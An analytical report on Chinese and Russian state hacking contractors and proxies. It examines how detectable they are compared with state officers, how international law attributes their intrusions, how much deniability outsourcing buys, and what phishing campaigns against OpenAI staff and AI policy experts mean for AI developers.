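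The argument that contractors and proxies are louder than a state's own hackers starts with payment per result. A company paid for each mailbox has reason to make many quick attempts, as the worked example for i-Soon illustrated, and someone might notice each attempt.

Speculative hacking adds victims whom no customer asked for. A freelancer who finds a buyer for the data from one network in five has to break into fifty networks to make ten sales, while an officer with a list of ten targets needs to break into only ten.

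Selling to several buyers can also make an intrusion noisier. Hackers who sell access let another intruder into the victim's network, perhaps a clumsier one, whereas selling copied files doesn't affect the network, though more people then know about the theft. Pioneer Kitten sold access to ransomware gangs, which have to make themselves known to the victim to demand a ransom.

Sharing tools with other groups makes a contractor's intrusions easier to notice, though harder to attribute. Once a defender finds a piece of malware at one victim, security companies can search for it elsewhere. A contractor who uses the same malware as a dozen other groups can therefore lose access because of another group's mistake.

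Contractors who moonlight carry out operations that the state did not need, and some of these are inherently loud. SWP suggests that contractors may try to make money from a network just before defenders lock them out. In that case, the crime may not be what exposed the espionage, because the defenders were already responding.

When supervision is weak, nobody stops this behaviour, and Sichuan Silence is probably the best example. In April 2020 a researcher at the company used a previously unknown flaw to attack 81,000 firewalls, the devices that filter traffic entering a network, and broke into some of the organisations behind them. After seeing that defenders had begun repairs, the researcher deployed ransomware to hide the intrusions. The US Treasury said that without preventive measures the ransomware could have made an American energy company's oil rigs malfunction, endangering the crews.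 SWP argues that each contractor judges risk differently, so the ministry overseeing them may take on large risks unintentionally.

Each step of the argument is plausible, but no single case contains all of them. i-Soon allegedly took payment per mailbox and hacked on speculation, but prosecutors do not accuse it of demanding ransoms. Chengdu 404's staff allegedly did demand ransoms, but the public evidence does not show how its government customers paid. Xu and Zhang had officers choosing mailboxes for them, so the point about speculation hardly applies to them. If the argument is right, we should therefore expect some contractors to be loud, depending on how they earn their money, but not all.

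### The tiers of Chinese contractors

SentinelOne puts i-Soon in the lowest tier of Chinese contractors, Chengdu 404 a step higher, and Xu and Zhang's companies closest to the government. It calls firms like i-Soon "bottom feeders" that often work as subcontractors for better ones. Chengdu 404 had steady business and several offices, and was at one point China's most prolific hacking group.

Front companies are separate from these tiers because they belong to the state. US prosecutors link the front company in Wuhan, which belonged to the Hubei branch of the MSS, to the hacking group APT31. The US Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* describes that group's targets as American businesses and politicians, and critics of China. i-Soon had many of the same kinds of targets, so an outsider could not have told from the targets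 alone which company belonged to the ministry.

If SentinelOne is right, i-Soon is a poor guide to the better contractors. SentinelOne rates Hafnium among China's best hacking groups, partly because of its zero-days. It also thinks Zhang's company, Shanghai Firetech, was very likely behind other campaigns that analysts track under different names. But analysts noticed those campaigns, so they would be evidence that Firetech was hard to identify, not that it was quiet. Firetech's tools for Apple computers are a better candidate for quiet work, because nobody has reported Hafnium using such tools, though the company may never have used them.

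The tiers rank firms by their business and their closeness to the state, not by how much noise they make, and each tier has only one or two examples. Private crime does not decline steadily from the bottom tier to the top, since Chengdu 404, in the middle, has the longest record of it. Having a zero-day does not make a firm quiet, since Sichuan Silence used one against tens of thousands of devices.

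Kozy made a different argument against the view that contractors are a liability. Spying by the MSS and its contractors had increased markedly by 2022, which Kozy took as a sign that the ministry's model suits espionage. The government would presumably have hired fewer contractors if it had found them unbearably noisy, but it might have accepted the noise because they were cheap or because exposure did it little harm.

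### Officers who were loud

Unit 61398, a Chinese army unit, is the most useful comparison because it spied, as most Chinese contractors do. Mandiant estimated that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people worked there. They stole hundreds of terabytes from at least 141 organisations and could steal from dozens of them at once. In January 2011 alone, according to Lawfare, the unit broke into the networks of at least 17 new victims in ten industries.

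This operation was loud in its number of victims, but it looks quieter when measured by time, because the unit kept its access to a network for almost a year on average and for 1,764 days in one case. The victims may explain this as much as the hackers do, since many companies watched their networks less closely then than they do now. So a contractor caught within a month in 2025 may have been more careful than a soldier who went undetected for a year in 2010.

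The unit was also sloppy. Securosis, a security research firm, noted that investigators could follow the phone numbers its hackers gave when opening false Gmail accounts and the usernames they used to register domains. According to Securosis, China's internet censorship also seemed to force the hackers to do some of this work from hacked computers abroad, where Mandiant could watch. Contractors in China face the same censorship, so this cause has nothing to do with who employs the hackers.

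NotPetya was much louder, and the hackers were officers of Russian military intelligence. According to SWP, Unit 74455 took the encryption from existing ransomware and altered it so that it would spread uncontrollably and nobody could recover the files. The officers were trying to cause damage, so CARR, which also attacked in public, is a fairer comparison than a contractor stealing email. The officers did far more visible damage than CARR's volunteers.

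These examples show that government officers can be careless or loud. But they are among the most famous cases of their kind, so they do not prove that officers are as loud as contractors on average.

### Why quiet contractors are missing from the record

A contractor enters the public record only when someone notices an intrusion, leaks the company's files, or arrests or indicts its staff. The known cases therefore probably overstate how noisy contractors are. The same is probably true of state officers, so this bias makes the comparison unfair only if investigators are more likely to miss or misidentify the quiet members of one group.

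There is reason to think contractors and proxies are louder than a state's own hackers. Canfil notes that people generally take sophistication as a sign that a government carried out an attack itself, which overlooks attacks that a government outsourced. They may therefore mistake a skilled contractor for a state officer.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a country has 100 teams of contractors and 100 teams of officers, and half of each are careless. Investigators discover 40 percent of the careless teams and 10 percent of the careful ones. They then know of 25 teams of each kind, including 20 careless ones. Because 80 percent of the known teams of each kind are careless, contractors and officers both look worse than they are, by the same amount.

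Now suppose investigators mistake the five careful contractor teams for officers. Every known contractor team would then be careless, compared with 20 of the 30 supposed officer teams, or 67 percent. The mistake creates a gap of 33 percentage points between two groups that are equally careful.

Another bias is that companies leave business records, so a contractor may be easier to name than a military officer even if it hacks just as carefully. *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (Krebs on Security, 2024) reports that in October 2023, four months before i-Soon's files leaked, the analyst Mei Danowski described a lawsuit by Chengdu 404 against i-Soon over a software contract. SentinelOne learned much about Firetech from its patents, job advertisements and staff insurance. Military units usually leave fewer such traces, though Mandiant discovered that China Telecom had supplied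 Unit 61398 with special fibre-optic lines.

Prosecutors also choose what to publish. SentinelOne suggests that the FBI may have limited the charges against Xu and Zhang to activity already publicly known as Hafnium and withheld what it knew about their other campaigns. If so, the public record includes their most famous operation but omits quieter ones.

Some biases make proxies look quieter. Security companies watched Russia's hacking units closely after American indictments named some of their members, and SWP thinks this puts the units at risk of early discovery. One reason to use an outsider is that nobody is looking for them yet. A new proxy may therefore go unnoticed for longer than a well-known officer who uses the same methods.

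Nobody can calculate the combined effect of these biases, because their sizes are unknown and they do not all skew the evidence in the same direction. Adding more cases would not solve this problem if they came to light in the same ways as the existing ones.

### The nearest thing to a comparative study

No published study seems to have compared how quickly victims detect contractors and state officers. *Sicherheit durch Verschleierung* ("Security through Obfuscation"; Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath, 2023) has the most relevant data. It covers 1,265 publicly known operations from 2000 to 2019 and attributes 309 to state-sponsored proxies, including 105 to Chinese proxies and 59 to Russian ones.

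About 25 percent of the Russian proxy operations were disruptive, compared with under 3 percent of the Chinese ones. The Russian figure includes leaks of stolen data meant to cause political damage. Since both groups are proxies, the difference suggests that the sponsor's aims have a large effect on how visible an operation is, whoever carries it out.

The dataset cannot show whether outsiders are louder, because its proxies include salaried officers. Its list of Chinese proxies includes Unit 61398 and five other army groups. The best-known Russian examples are the power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, which Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath attribute to Sandworm, another name for the GRU's Unit 74455.

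The same hackers can also be reclassified over time. Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath note that analysts at first described the Russian group Fancy Bear as close to the GRU, but from about 2017 mostly attributed its attacks to the GRU directly. Classification is difficult partly because, as Chatham House (2026) observes, "cyber proxy" has no universally accepted definition, and many Russian hackers change roles over time.

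Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath also stress that the dataset is incomplete, and they are confident that it misses most of the operations carried out in those years. It records ten operations by army-linked Chinese groups and ten by MSS-linked groups under Hu Jintao. Under Xi Jinping, up to 2019, it records ten by army-linked groups and 26 by MSS-linked groups. The increase may mean that the MSS and its contractors hacked more, as Kozy believed, or that victims noticed more of what they did.

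Akoto (2022), in *Accountability and cyber conflict*, studies why more states do not outsource hacking and argues that governments are less willing to do so when others can hold them accountable for it. The paper does not examine how proxies behave.

### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would have to compare contractors and officers who worked for the same country in the same years, against similar targets and for the same purpose. For each intrusion, they would need the date the hackers got in and the date the victim first noticed, or the date the access ended if nobody noticed.

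They would also need a way to find intrusions that victims missed. A contractor's internal files, a server seized by police or a cooperating defendant can reveal these. In this respect, leaks and seizures are better evidence of loudness than victims' reports, although a leaker may choose the most embarrassing files.

The number of detections divided by the total days of access is a better measure of loudness than the number of victims who noticed, because an intruder who stays longer gives the victim more time to notice. The figures below are invented.

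| | Contractors | State officers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 60 | 10 |
| Average length of access | 50 days | 300 days |
| Total days of access | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Intrusions detected | 12 | 6 |
| Share detected | 20% | 60% |
| Detections per 1,000 days of access | 4 | 2 |

The officers look three times as loud as the contractors by share of intrusions detected, but the contractors are twice as loud by days of access. The contractors' victims also detected twice as many intrusions in total, and that total matters most to a government worried about embarrassment. A study would have to report all three measures.

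i-Soon and the front company in Wuhan would be a good pair to start with. Both date from 2010, both worked in China, and both targeted the government's critics abroad. But only i-Soon's internal files have leaked, so researchers have no comparable list of the front company's victims.

A second approach is to compare groups that used the same tool at the same time. From 28 February 2021, other Chinese state-linked groups and criminals attacked Exchange through the same flaws that Xu and Zhang had been using for at least four weeks. Victims' logs after that date could show which groups entered the most servers and which defenders noticed first. Researchers would still have to work out who employed each group.

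### Explanations that do not depend on the employer

The value and defences of the target may explain much of the difference between careful and crude hacking. Crude methods can succeed against a poorly guarded organisation. If a government gives its hardest targets to officers and its best contractors, and leaves the easier ones to firms like i-Soon, those firms will look crude partly because their targets don't require more care. Well-guarded targets also detect more intruders, so a careful team that attacks a defence ministry may get caught sooner than a careless one that attacks a university.

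China seems to divide the work in a similar way. SWP reports that China's leaders keep the riskiest operations, such as those that could endanger another country's critical infrastructure, under strict military command. They leave long-running espionage to the MSS and an industry of more than 100 contractors. Comparing all Chinese officers with all Chinese contractors would therefore partly mean comparing two kinds of operation.

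A customer who wants a steady supply of stolen data has reason to prefer hackers who stay hidden, whether they are soldiers or contractors. Unit 61398, for example, took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months. A customer who wants a single document can accept more noise.

Hackers also hurry when they expect a flaw to be patched soon. This may explain some of the rush before Microsoft's Exchange fix, and Chengdu 404's hackers faced a similar deadline when they attacked newly published flaws in 2019 and 2020. A state's own officers would face the same deadline with the same flaw. A government could order its officers to hold back, but it could also give that order to a closely directed contractor.

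AI tools make wide, fast attacks easier for everyone, as the spread of Artex suggests. If officers and contractors use the same agents in the same way, their intrusions should become more alike. Differences in pay could still matter, because a hacker who earns a fee for every mailbox gains from each additional attempt that AI makes possible, whereas an officer with ten assigned targets gains little from attacking a thousand others. AI could also make careful work easier, for example by preparing a separate set of servers for each victim. Whether hackers use it that way depends on whether anyone rewards them for staying hidden.

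The cases support only the claim that hackers who break in on speculation, or who use a state's tools and access for private crime, create victims the state did not need and so give defenders more chances to notice them. The evidence does not establish that a contractor working to specific orders is louder than a state officer with the same target, tools and deadline.

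## How much deniability does outsourcing buy?

Even if contractors are no noisier than officers, a government may prefer them because it can disown them. In its 2025 notice on Chinese freelancers and security companies, the FBI wrote that such hackers give Beijing "a layer of plausible deniability". Yet the same notice gave the number of i-Soon's customers in the two ministries and announced charges against two police officers. Using contractors had not hidden the state's role from American investigators, but it may still have been useful, depending on what an accuser needs to establish.

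### Four questions about one intrusion

Take the attack that knocked a New York newspaper's website offline in December 2016. An investigator could ask four things about it.

- Which machines did the traffic come from? Engineers work this out from logs, malicious software and internet addresses.
- Which person or company controlled the machines? Prosecutors allege that it was i-Soon.
- Which agency, if any, ordered the attack? Prosecutors name Wang Liyu, an MPS officer in Chengdu.
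- Is the Chinese state legally responsible? That depends on what Wang told i-Soon to do, and on whether the attack broke international law.

Hiring a contractor mainly obscures who gave the order, and therefore whether the state is legally responsible. It does little to hide the machines used, because officers and contractors can rent the same servers and hijack the same routers. It also doesn't reliably hide the person at the keyboard.

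In January 2022, hackers attacked Ukrainian government systems in an operation called WhisperGate. According to *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025), US prosecutors eventually charged a Russian civilian and five members of the GRU's Unit 29155. By identifying the five officers, prosecutors also identified the agency. If they identified an i-Soon employee instead, any of at least 43 bureaus could have ordered the intrusion, or perhaps nobody did.

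Good evidence about which company carried out an intrusion can still leave the customer uncertain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose investigators are certain that i-Soon carried out an intrusion and that one of the 43 bureaus ordered it. If every bureau is equally likely, the chance of picking the right one is about 2 percent. If the stolen files then make one bureau 20 times as likely as any other, its probability rises to 20 ÷ (20 + 42), or about 32 percent, so an accusation against that bureau would still probably be wrong.

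Governments can avoid this problem by making a broader accusation. In July 2021 the United States and its allies blamed the MSS as a whole for the Exchange attacks, four years before prosecutors publicly named the Shanghai bureau or its contractors. Governments need not answer the four questions in order, and a diplomat may need only the name of a ministry, while a prosecutor needs the name of a person.

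### When a hacker's act counts as the state's

The usual starting point in law is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them.

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, and the GRU is an organ of the Russian state. The Tallinn Manual is an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) summarises the manual's view that it makes little difference whether a state organ followed its instructions, exceeded them or had none.

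Contractors mostly come under Article 8, which makes a state responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state that instructs a company to break into one network is not automatically responsible if the company breaks into another. The state is generally legally responsible when its own officers exceed their orders, but it avoids much of that responsibility when contractors do.

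The standard for control comes from a 1986 International Court of Justice judgment about the Contras, rebels whom the United States financed, trained and armed while they fought Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support itself violated international law, but it did not treat the Contras' own abuses as American acts. That would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place, and the Contras' general dependence on American support was not enough.

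Chatham House concludes that under this standard a state is not responsible merely because it funds hackers or suggests targets. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control", for organised groups in armed conflict. The choice of test could decide a case like the one involving CARR, a pro-Russian group. A GRU officer's alleged instructions about what kinds of victims to attack might amount to overall control, but a court applying the stricter test would want evidence about each attack.

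Hacking is easiest to attribute to a state under Article 8 when the state ordered it. Xu Zewei was allegedly instructed to copy particular virologists' mailboxes, so the theft of that mail would count as China's act if the messages about those instructions are genuine. The instructions would not necessarily cover the earlier break-in at the university, because Xu may have chosen that target himself.

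Speculative hacking is harder to attribute to a state. i-Soon's first break-in at the American religious organisation was probably its own act, because no agency had ordered it. An agency allegedly directed i-Soon later, and anything i-Soon did under that direction could be the state's act.

If a bureau only buys a finished copy of the data, a lawyer might turn to Article 11, under which a state becomes responsible for conduct it acknowledges and adopts as its own. A secret purchase does not seem to qualify. Even public sympathy is usually not enough. In 2017 Vladimir Putin spoke of the theoretical possibility that patriotic hackers had interfered in US elections, and Chatham House thinks his remark was unlikely to meet the test.

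A state that tolerates crime is not responsible for the crime itself, but it may be responsible for failing to stop it. The principle of due diligence requires states not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. Most states that have published a position regard it as binding in cyberspace. The United States and Britain have both taken action against i-Soon, but they do not think the principle is customary law. Their position weakens the legal argument that would best fit China's tolerance of private hackers.

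### What the legal gap protects

A legal claim against a state must show both that the act is attributable to the state and that it broke a rule. According to the Korean case study, the Tallinn Manual finds no international law against cyber espionage as such, though an intrusion may violate another state's sovereignty if its effects are severe enough. If an MSS officer had personally copied the virologists' mail, it would have been just as unclear whether China had broken international law. Using a contractor for ordinary data theft therefore gives the state little extra legal protection.

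Outsourcing protects a state more when the hackers cause damage. If a state is legally responsible for a destructive attack, the victim may take countermeasures, which are proportionate responses that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disabling servers in the responsible state. Countermeasures are harder to justify when nobody can prove that a contractor acted on the state's orders. The victim could instead plead necessity, which does not require it to attribute the attack to a state, but the conditions are strict and include grave and imminent danger.

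Governments have hardly used these rules. Chatham House reports that no state has explicitly tied a public accusation of hacking to a breach of international law, and no state has taken another to an international court over cyber operations. Some governments want to keep the rules vague because they hack too. Others may lack evidence or be unwilling to reveal it. Victim states normally respond by expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions and prosecuting individuals, which they can do without first proving that a state is responsible.

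### Do proxies still pay?

Scholars disagree about whether deniability is worth the risks to the sponsor. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan warn that a state that equips hackers may find its own tools turned against it, which they call a "Promethean dilemma". They also warn that hackers with bolder political aims than the state's may exceed their mandate and draw the state into a crisis.

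Both dangers arise only if the hackers have aims of their own and the state cannot restrain them. A state can reduce the risk by hiring people who want money rather than confrontation, need few of its tools, and live where its police can arrest them. i-Soon's staff fit that description. The second danger is more serious with a group such as CARR, whose members allegedly broke into the controls of American drinking water systems. But the GRU may have wanted attacks of that kind, in which case CARR was not defying it.

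Justin Canfil, whose 2016 model set out when outsourcing would benefit a state, raised a different objection in 2022, arguing that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile. One possible reason is that governments often blame a sponsor without enough evidence to convict it. A state that hires a proxy spends money and gives up some control, and deniability makes up for this only if victims hesitate to assign blame. Victims can also reason from motive, and Canfil proposed in 2016 that investigators narrow the suspects by asking which states had the capacity and incentive to delegate an attack.

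Reasoning from motive can mislead because several states may want the same thing, and a clever attacker can imitate the most likely suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a formal model of this problem with several possible attackers. When one becomes more aggressive, it attracts more suspicion, and the others can attack more freely because the victim is less likely to blame them. The model also shows that better attribution need not improve deterrence. For example, a victim that gets better at detecting attacks but not at identifying attackers may face more incidents in which it does not know whom to punish.

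Canfil's objection also matters less to a state that outsources for reasons other than deniability. A city police bureau that buys stolen email from i-Soon may do so because it has no hackers of its own. It would presumably keep buying even if every foreign government blamed China for the theft.

### Denials that few people believe

Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that a denial need not be believable to be useful. They found that the target of covert action, in which a state secretly tries to change events abroad, often knew who was behind it. In the 1960s, for example, Britain supported operations against Egyptian interests in Yemen, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent the people running them a Christmas card. Cormac and Aldrich call such operations implausibly deniable, meaning that the sponsor's role is apparent but unacknowledged.

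They think states benefit from this in several ways. An unacknowledged operation can show resolve without forcing the other side into open conflict, because both governments can pretend not to know about it. During the Cold War, this pretence sometimes helped prevent escalation. Ambiguity also slows institutions that act by agreement, such as NATO, because members can disagree about what happened and how to respond. An open admission would make condemnation and retaliation harder to avoid.

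Cormac and Aldrich base part of their case on the fact that governments kept choosing operations they could not really hide, from which they infer some reason besides self-delusion. But governments can repeat a mistake, and Cormac and Aldrich themselves think the United States had not worked out a sophisticated doctrine of secrecy. Their examples are also mostly paramilitary and political operations, which differ from espionage because a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail has nothing to communicate to the ministry and would rather it never noticed.

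A more basic problem with using this argument to explain why states hire contractors is that a state can issue an implausible denial whoever did the hacking, as Russia did after the breach of the Democratic National Committee. If such a denial works equally well when the state's own officers did the hacking, it is not a reason to hire outsiders.

Sukin and Hedgecock offer evidence that using outsiders does make a difference. They distinguish deniability from uncertainty. A victim may know who the sponsor is and still respond differently because the sponsor acted through someone else. To test this, they had 735 cadets at the US Military Academy read about an attack on American forces in Somalia whose casualties were four soldiers and eight civilians. Each cadet read one version of the story, in which either an armed attack or a cyberattack was carried out by the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored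 by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and then chose a response.

Of the cadets who read that the Iranian army was responsible, 27 percent wanted a physical attack on Iran. Of those who read that Iranian-sponsored insurgents were responsible, 7 percent did, even though 71 percent thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. Sukin and Hedgecock also cite earlier experiments by Scott Williamson, in which using a proxy reduced the blame people placed on the sponsor but not their wish to retaliate against the proxy.

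Although the cadets were more lenient toward proxies in some ways, they chose an escalatory response in 27.5 percent of cases when insurgents attacked, against 13.5 percent when the Iranian army did. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the study counted striking Iran as escalation after an insurgent attack but as a proportional response after an armed attack by Iran's army. A cadet choosing at random would therefore have escalated more often against proxies. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge this and show that the choices were not random. The fall from 27 to 7 percent does not depend on how escalation was defined.

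This scenario is very different from a Chinese company stealing email. The cadets imagined an attack with casualties, had no classified evidence, and did not have to negotiate with Iran afterwards. The American response to i-Soon partly fits the finding, because prosecutors charged eight employees and two junior state officials who worked with them, not a minister. But the United States has also responded to hacking by GRU officers with criminal charges against individuals, so the mild response to i-Soon may have had little to do with its being a company.

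### From intrusion to public naming

The time between an intrusion and a public accusation roughly measures how long deniability lasts. The table counts from the earliest known or alleged date of each operation. "Unclear" means the public record has no reliable date.

| Operation | Who did it | Country named | Agency named | Company named | Person named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York newspaper, December 2016 | Contractor (i-Soon) | Unclear | 8 years 3 months | 8 years 3 months | 8 years 3 months |
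| Encrypted messaging company, by March 2015 | Contractor (Chengdu 404) | Unclear | No agency charged | 5 years 6 months | 5 years 6 months |
| Exchange servers, about January 2021 | Closely directed contractors, then others | 2 months | 6 months (MSS) | 4 years 6 months | 4 years 6 months |
| Telephone networks, 2021 or earlier | Salt Typhoon; companies' role unclear | Over 3 years | Over 4 years (army and MSS, as customers) | About 4 years | None |
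| US Treasury, September 2024 | Allegedly a freelancer (Yin) and others | Within 4 months | About 4 months (an "affiliation" with the MSS) | None | About 4 months |
| Yahoo, early 2014 | FSB officers and criminals | About 3 years | About 3 years | None | About 3 years |
| WhisperGate, January 2022 | GRU officers and a civilian | Unclear | 1 year 3 months | None | 2 years 5 months (civilian); 2 years 8 months (officers) |
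| Stryker, March 2026 | Iranian ministry's own hackers | 8 days | 8 days | None | None at that point |

These delays include the time before anyone noticed the intrusion, so they make a quiet operation look more deniable than it was. In the Exchange attacks, for example, Microsoft blamed hackers in China on the day it made the campaign public, so the two months before that reflect stealth rather than successful denial.

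Accusations did not consistently take longer when states used contractors instead of their own officers. Governments blamed the MSS for the Exchange attacks within six months, while Microsoft took 15 months to connect WhisperGate with the GRU. Xu and Zhang took longer to identify publicly than the WhisperGate officers, but Yin's name became public within months of the Treasury breach. US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over NotPetya in 2020, about three years after the attack. There are too few cases for an average to mean much.

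Some of the delay also arose because American prosecutors chose to keep charges secret. They charged Xu and Zhang in November 2023, so identifying the two took at most 34 months, rather than 54. The gap between charge and disclosure was much longer for Yin, whose 2017 indictment was not released until March 2025, as SentinelOne notes. For more than seven years after charging him, prosecutors left the Chinese government able to deny working with him.

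Officials may have good reasons to delay public blame, such as hoping that a suspect will travel or wanting to keep watching a server. Egloff argues in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that more public attribution is not always better, because it carries risks that governments often understand badly. So a sponsor that hasn't been publicly blamed cannot tell whether its contractor hid well or whether a foreign agency is monitoring the contractor's communications.

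### The evidence companies create

A company needs customers, staff and money, and all three create records, such as i-Soon's leaked chats, Chengdu 404's lawsuit and Shanghai Firetech's patents. SentinelOne also used business registrations to trace the earlier ventures of Firetech's founders. Until 2016, one of these, the app for students, belonged to a company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. In 2015, Firetech's future chief executive gave a public talk at a Beijing university about recovering files from encrypted Apple computers. Five years later, the firm sought legal protection for a similar tool.

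An intelligence service can order its officers not to file patents or advertise their skills. It can presumably also stop them from taking holidays in countries where they might be arrested, as Xu was in Italy. Private hackers live more openly because they are building careers and businesses. Some also live abroad, like Karim Baratov in Canada, or have business partners abroad, like the two Malaysian businessmen in the APT41 case, and foreign police can reach these people.

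Most of these records identify a company or a person without showing who placed an order. Firetech's patents show what it could do but not who its customers were. The leaked i-Soon contracts and Xu's alleged messages to the Shanghai bureau are much more damaging to the state because they connect a hacker with a customer. Officers create messages too, and in the Yahoo case, instructions that FSB officers sent each other ended up in an indictment.

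Business records are also more useful for confirming a suspicion than for starting one. SentinelOne examined Firetech's patents after prosecutors named the company. Without the indictment, few analysts would have had reason to examine one small Shanghai firm among the thousands that file software patents.

Outsourcing still adds a good deal of confusion, partly because so many groups share tools such as ShadowPad. SentinelOne suggests that Firetech may have sold tools to other MSS offices, and analysts would then track those offices' operations under names other than Hafnium. In Russia, according to Chatham House, the disorderly mixture of officers, criminals and activists helps the state because it confuses outsiders about who did what and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

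A government can benefit from this confusion without planning it. Chinese bureaus probably buy from the same companies because those companies sell what the bureaus want. But the more bureaus a company serves, the more its exposure reveals. Anyone who obtains i-Soon's files learns about dozens of customers, whereas a front company's files would mainly expose the one office that ran it.

### Prevented, delayed or softened

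Outsourcing has not prevented accusers from identifying the country behind the best-known operations, but it can delay or prevent identification of the office that gave an order. Chengdu 404 is the clearest case, since prosecutors named its officers and described its government customers but charged no agency. Outsourcing may also soften the response once the sponsor is known, though the best evidence for that comes from cadets responding to a fictional attack.

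A government that hires contractors will find it hard to have both close control and strong deniability. Speculative hacking lets it issue a true denial, which is the most convincing kind, but only if it leaves the hackers alone. It then cannot choose the victims or call off a reckless operation. If it gives exact orders, as the Shanghai bureau allegedly did, it gets what it wants but creates messages that tie it to the theft.

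## What contractors and proxies mean for AI developers

An AI developer under attack has to respond long before anyone knows who is paying the hackers. In the best documented attempts on AI companies and AI specialists, investigators have identified a country but not a contractor, freelancer or government agency. There appears to be no public case of a state-linked group stealing a leading developer's secret model weights, so judgements about that risk rest on a few failed or unresolved attempts and on how the same kinds of hackers have treated other targets.

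### The 2024 phishing of OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 a group now known as SweetSpecter sent emails in which it posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment displayed supposed error messages while it installed SugarGh0st, malware that lets an intruder control a computer, take screenshots and copy files. *Security Brief*, by the email security company Proofpoint, reported fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. In October, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) described an email sent to OpenAI staff in May with an attachment of the same name, so the two reports almost certainly describe the same campaign.

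OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside security team. It then found that its filters had already blocked the emails to work accounts. The hackers had also written to employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters don't cover. OpenAI says the attempts failed, but explains this only for the work accounts.

There is little evidence of who was responsible. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an older tool that Chinese-speaking hackers often use, and Proofpoint found traces of Chinese in earlier campaigns but nothing more to strengthen the attribution. Those campaigns targeted an American telephone company, an international media organisation and a government body in South Asia. Cisco Talos, the research team that first described SugarGh0st, saw the AI campaign as a sign that hackers were starting to use the tool against new kinds of target.

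SweetSpecter had also been using ChatGPT. OpenAI found accounts on the same infrastructure whose users had asked about software flaws, ways to attack a carmaker's systems, and subjects that would interest government employees. These varied interests are weak evidence that SweetSpecter was a contractor. They fit a company like i-Soon, which sold to dozens of bureaus with different needs, but they also fit a large intelligence service.

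It is also unclear whether the hackers wanted model weights. Proofpoint thought they were probably after non-public information about generative AI, partly because the email asked for contact with "technical personnel". They could have been seeking research plans, source code or initial access to the company's systems. A hacker who controlled one employee's laptop would normally still have to reach the systems that store the weights.

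### TA419 and the AI policy experts

The next well-documented campaign targeted people who study AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes it to TA419, a group Proofpoint considers aligned with China. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank to comment on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. From 8 July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. These emails invited experts to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls.

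The July emails contained no malicious link. TA419 sent a link to a fake Microsoft login page only after a target replied. *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the page forwarded to Microsoft whatever the victim typed, so the password and the one-time code both worked. The hackers could then take the cookie that kept the victim logged in. A second proof of identity helped defeat the phishing of the US Commerce Department in 2018, but an ordinary one-time code would not have stopped TA419. Hardware security keys offer better protection because they respond only to the genuine website.

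It is not known whether anyone fell for the emails. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, notes that Proofpoint neither identified victims nor directly linked the activity to the Chinese government. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets. Neither article names a contractor.

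Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in this campaign and thought the hackers wanted to know how the United States makes policy, not to steal technology. The people described in Greig's article worked for universities, think tanks and law firms, although its headline refers to "AI firms". The campaign was not an attempt to steal model weights, and counting it as an attack on AI developers would overstate how often hackers have tried to break into them.

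Developers still have some reason to care. i-Soon could read American diplomats' correspondence in the mailboxes of the South Korean foreign ministry and others. Policy experts presumably correspond with staff at AI companies, so hackers who got into an expert's mailbox could read those messages too. They could also write to the staff from the expert's account, which would be more convincing than a message from a stranger with a free email address.

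### How hackers approached a security company

Security companies resemble AI developers in some ways. They are well defended, they know that states are interested in them, and a successful intruder would gain much more than one company's emails. SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke* describes two incidents that the company attributes with high confidence to hackers linked to China.

In October 2024 hackers probed some of SentinelOne's internet-facing servers to see which ones they could reach. The company was already monitoring traffic to those servers and noticed immediately. It concluded that the hackers had not got in and were probably preparing for a later attack.

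Early in 2025 SentinelOne discovered an intrusion at a supplier that managed hardware for SentinelOne's employees. The intruders had installed ShadowPad, malware that many Chinese groups share. SentinelOne checked its own software, servers and equipment and found no sign of a break-in. It could not tell whether the hackers had chosen the supplier to reach the supplier's customers. The same wave of attacks hit more than 70 organisations between July 2024 and March 2025, including manufacturers, banks and government bodies, so the hackers may not have known that SentinelOne was a customer.

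The probing of SentinelOne has an indirect link to UNC5174, which analysts believe is an MSS contractor that specialises in getting into networks and then passes the access to other groups. SentinelOne loosely associates UNC5174 with a September 2024 intrusion at a large European media organisation, in which hackers exploited two software flaws a few days before the flaws became public. That intrusion shared tools with an attack on a South Asian government body, and that attack shared infrastructure with the probing. SentinelOne notes that one supplier may manage servers for several Chinese groups, in which case the shared infrastructure would not show that the same hackers were involved.

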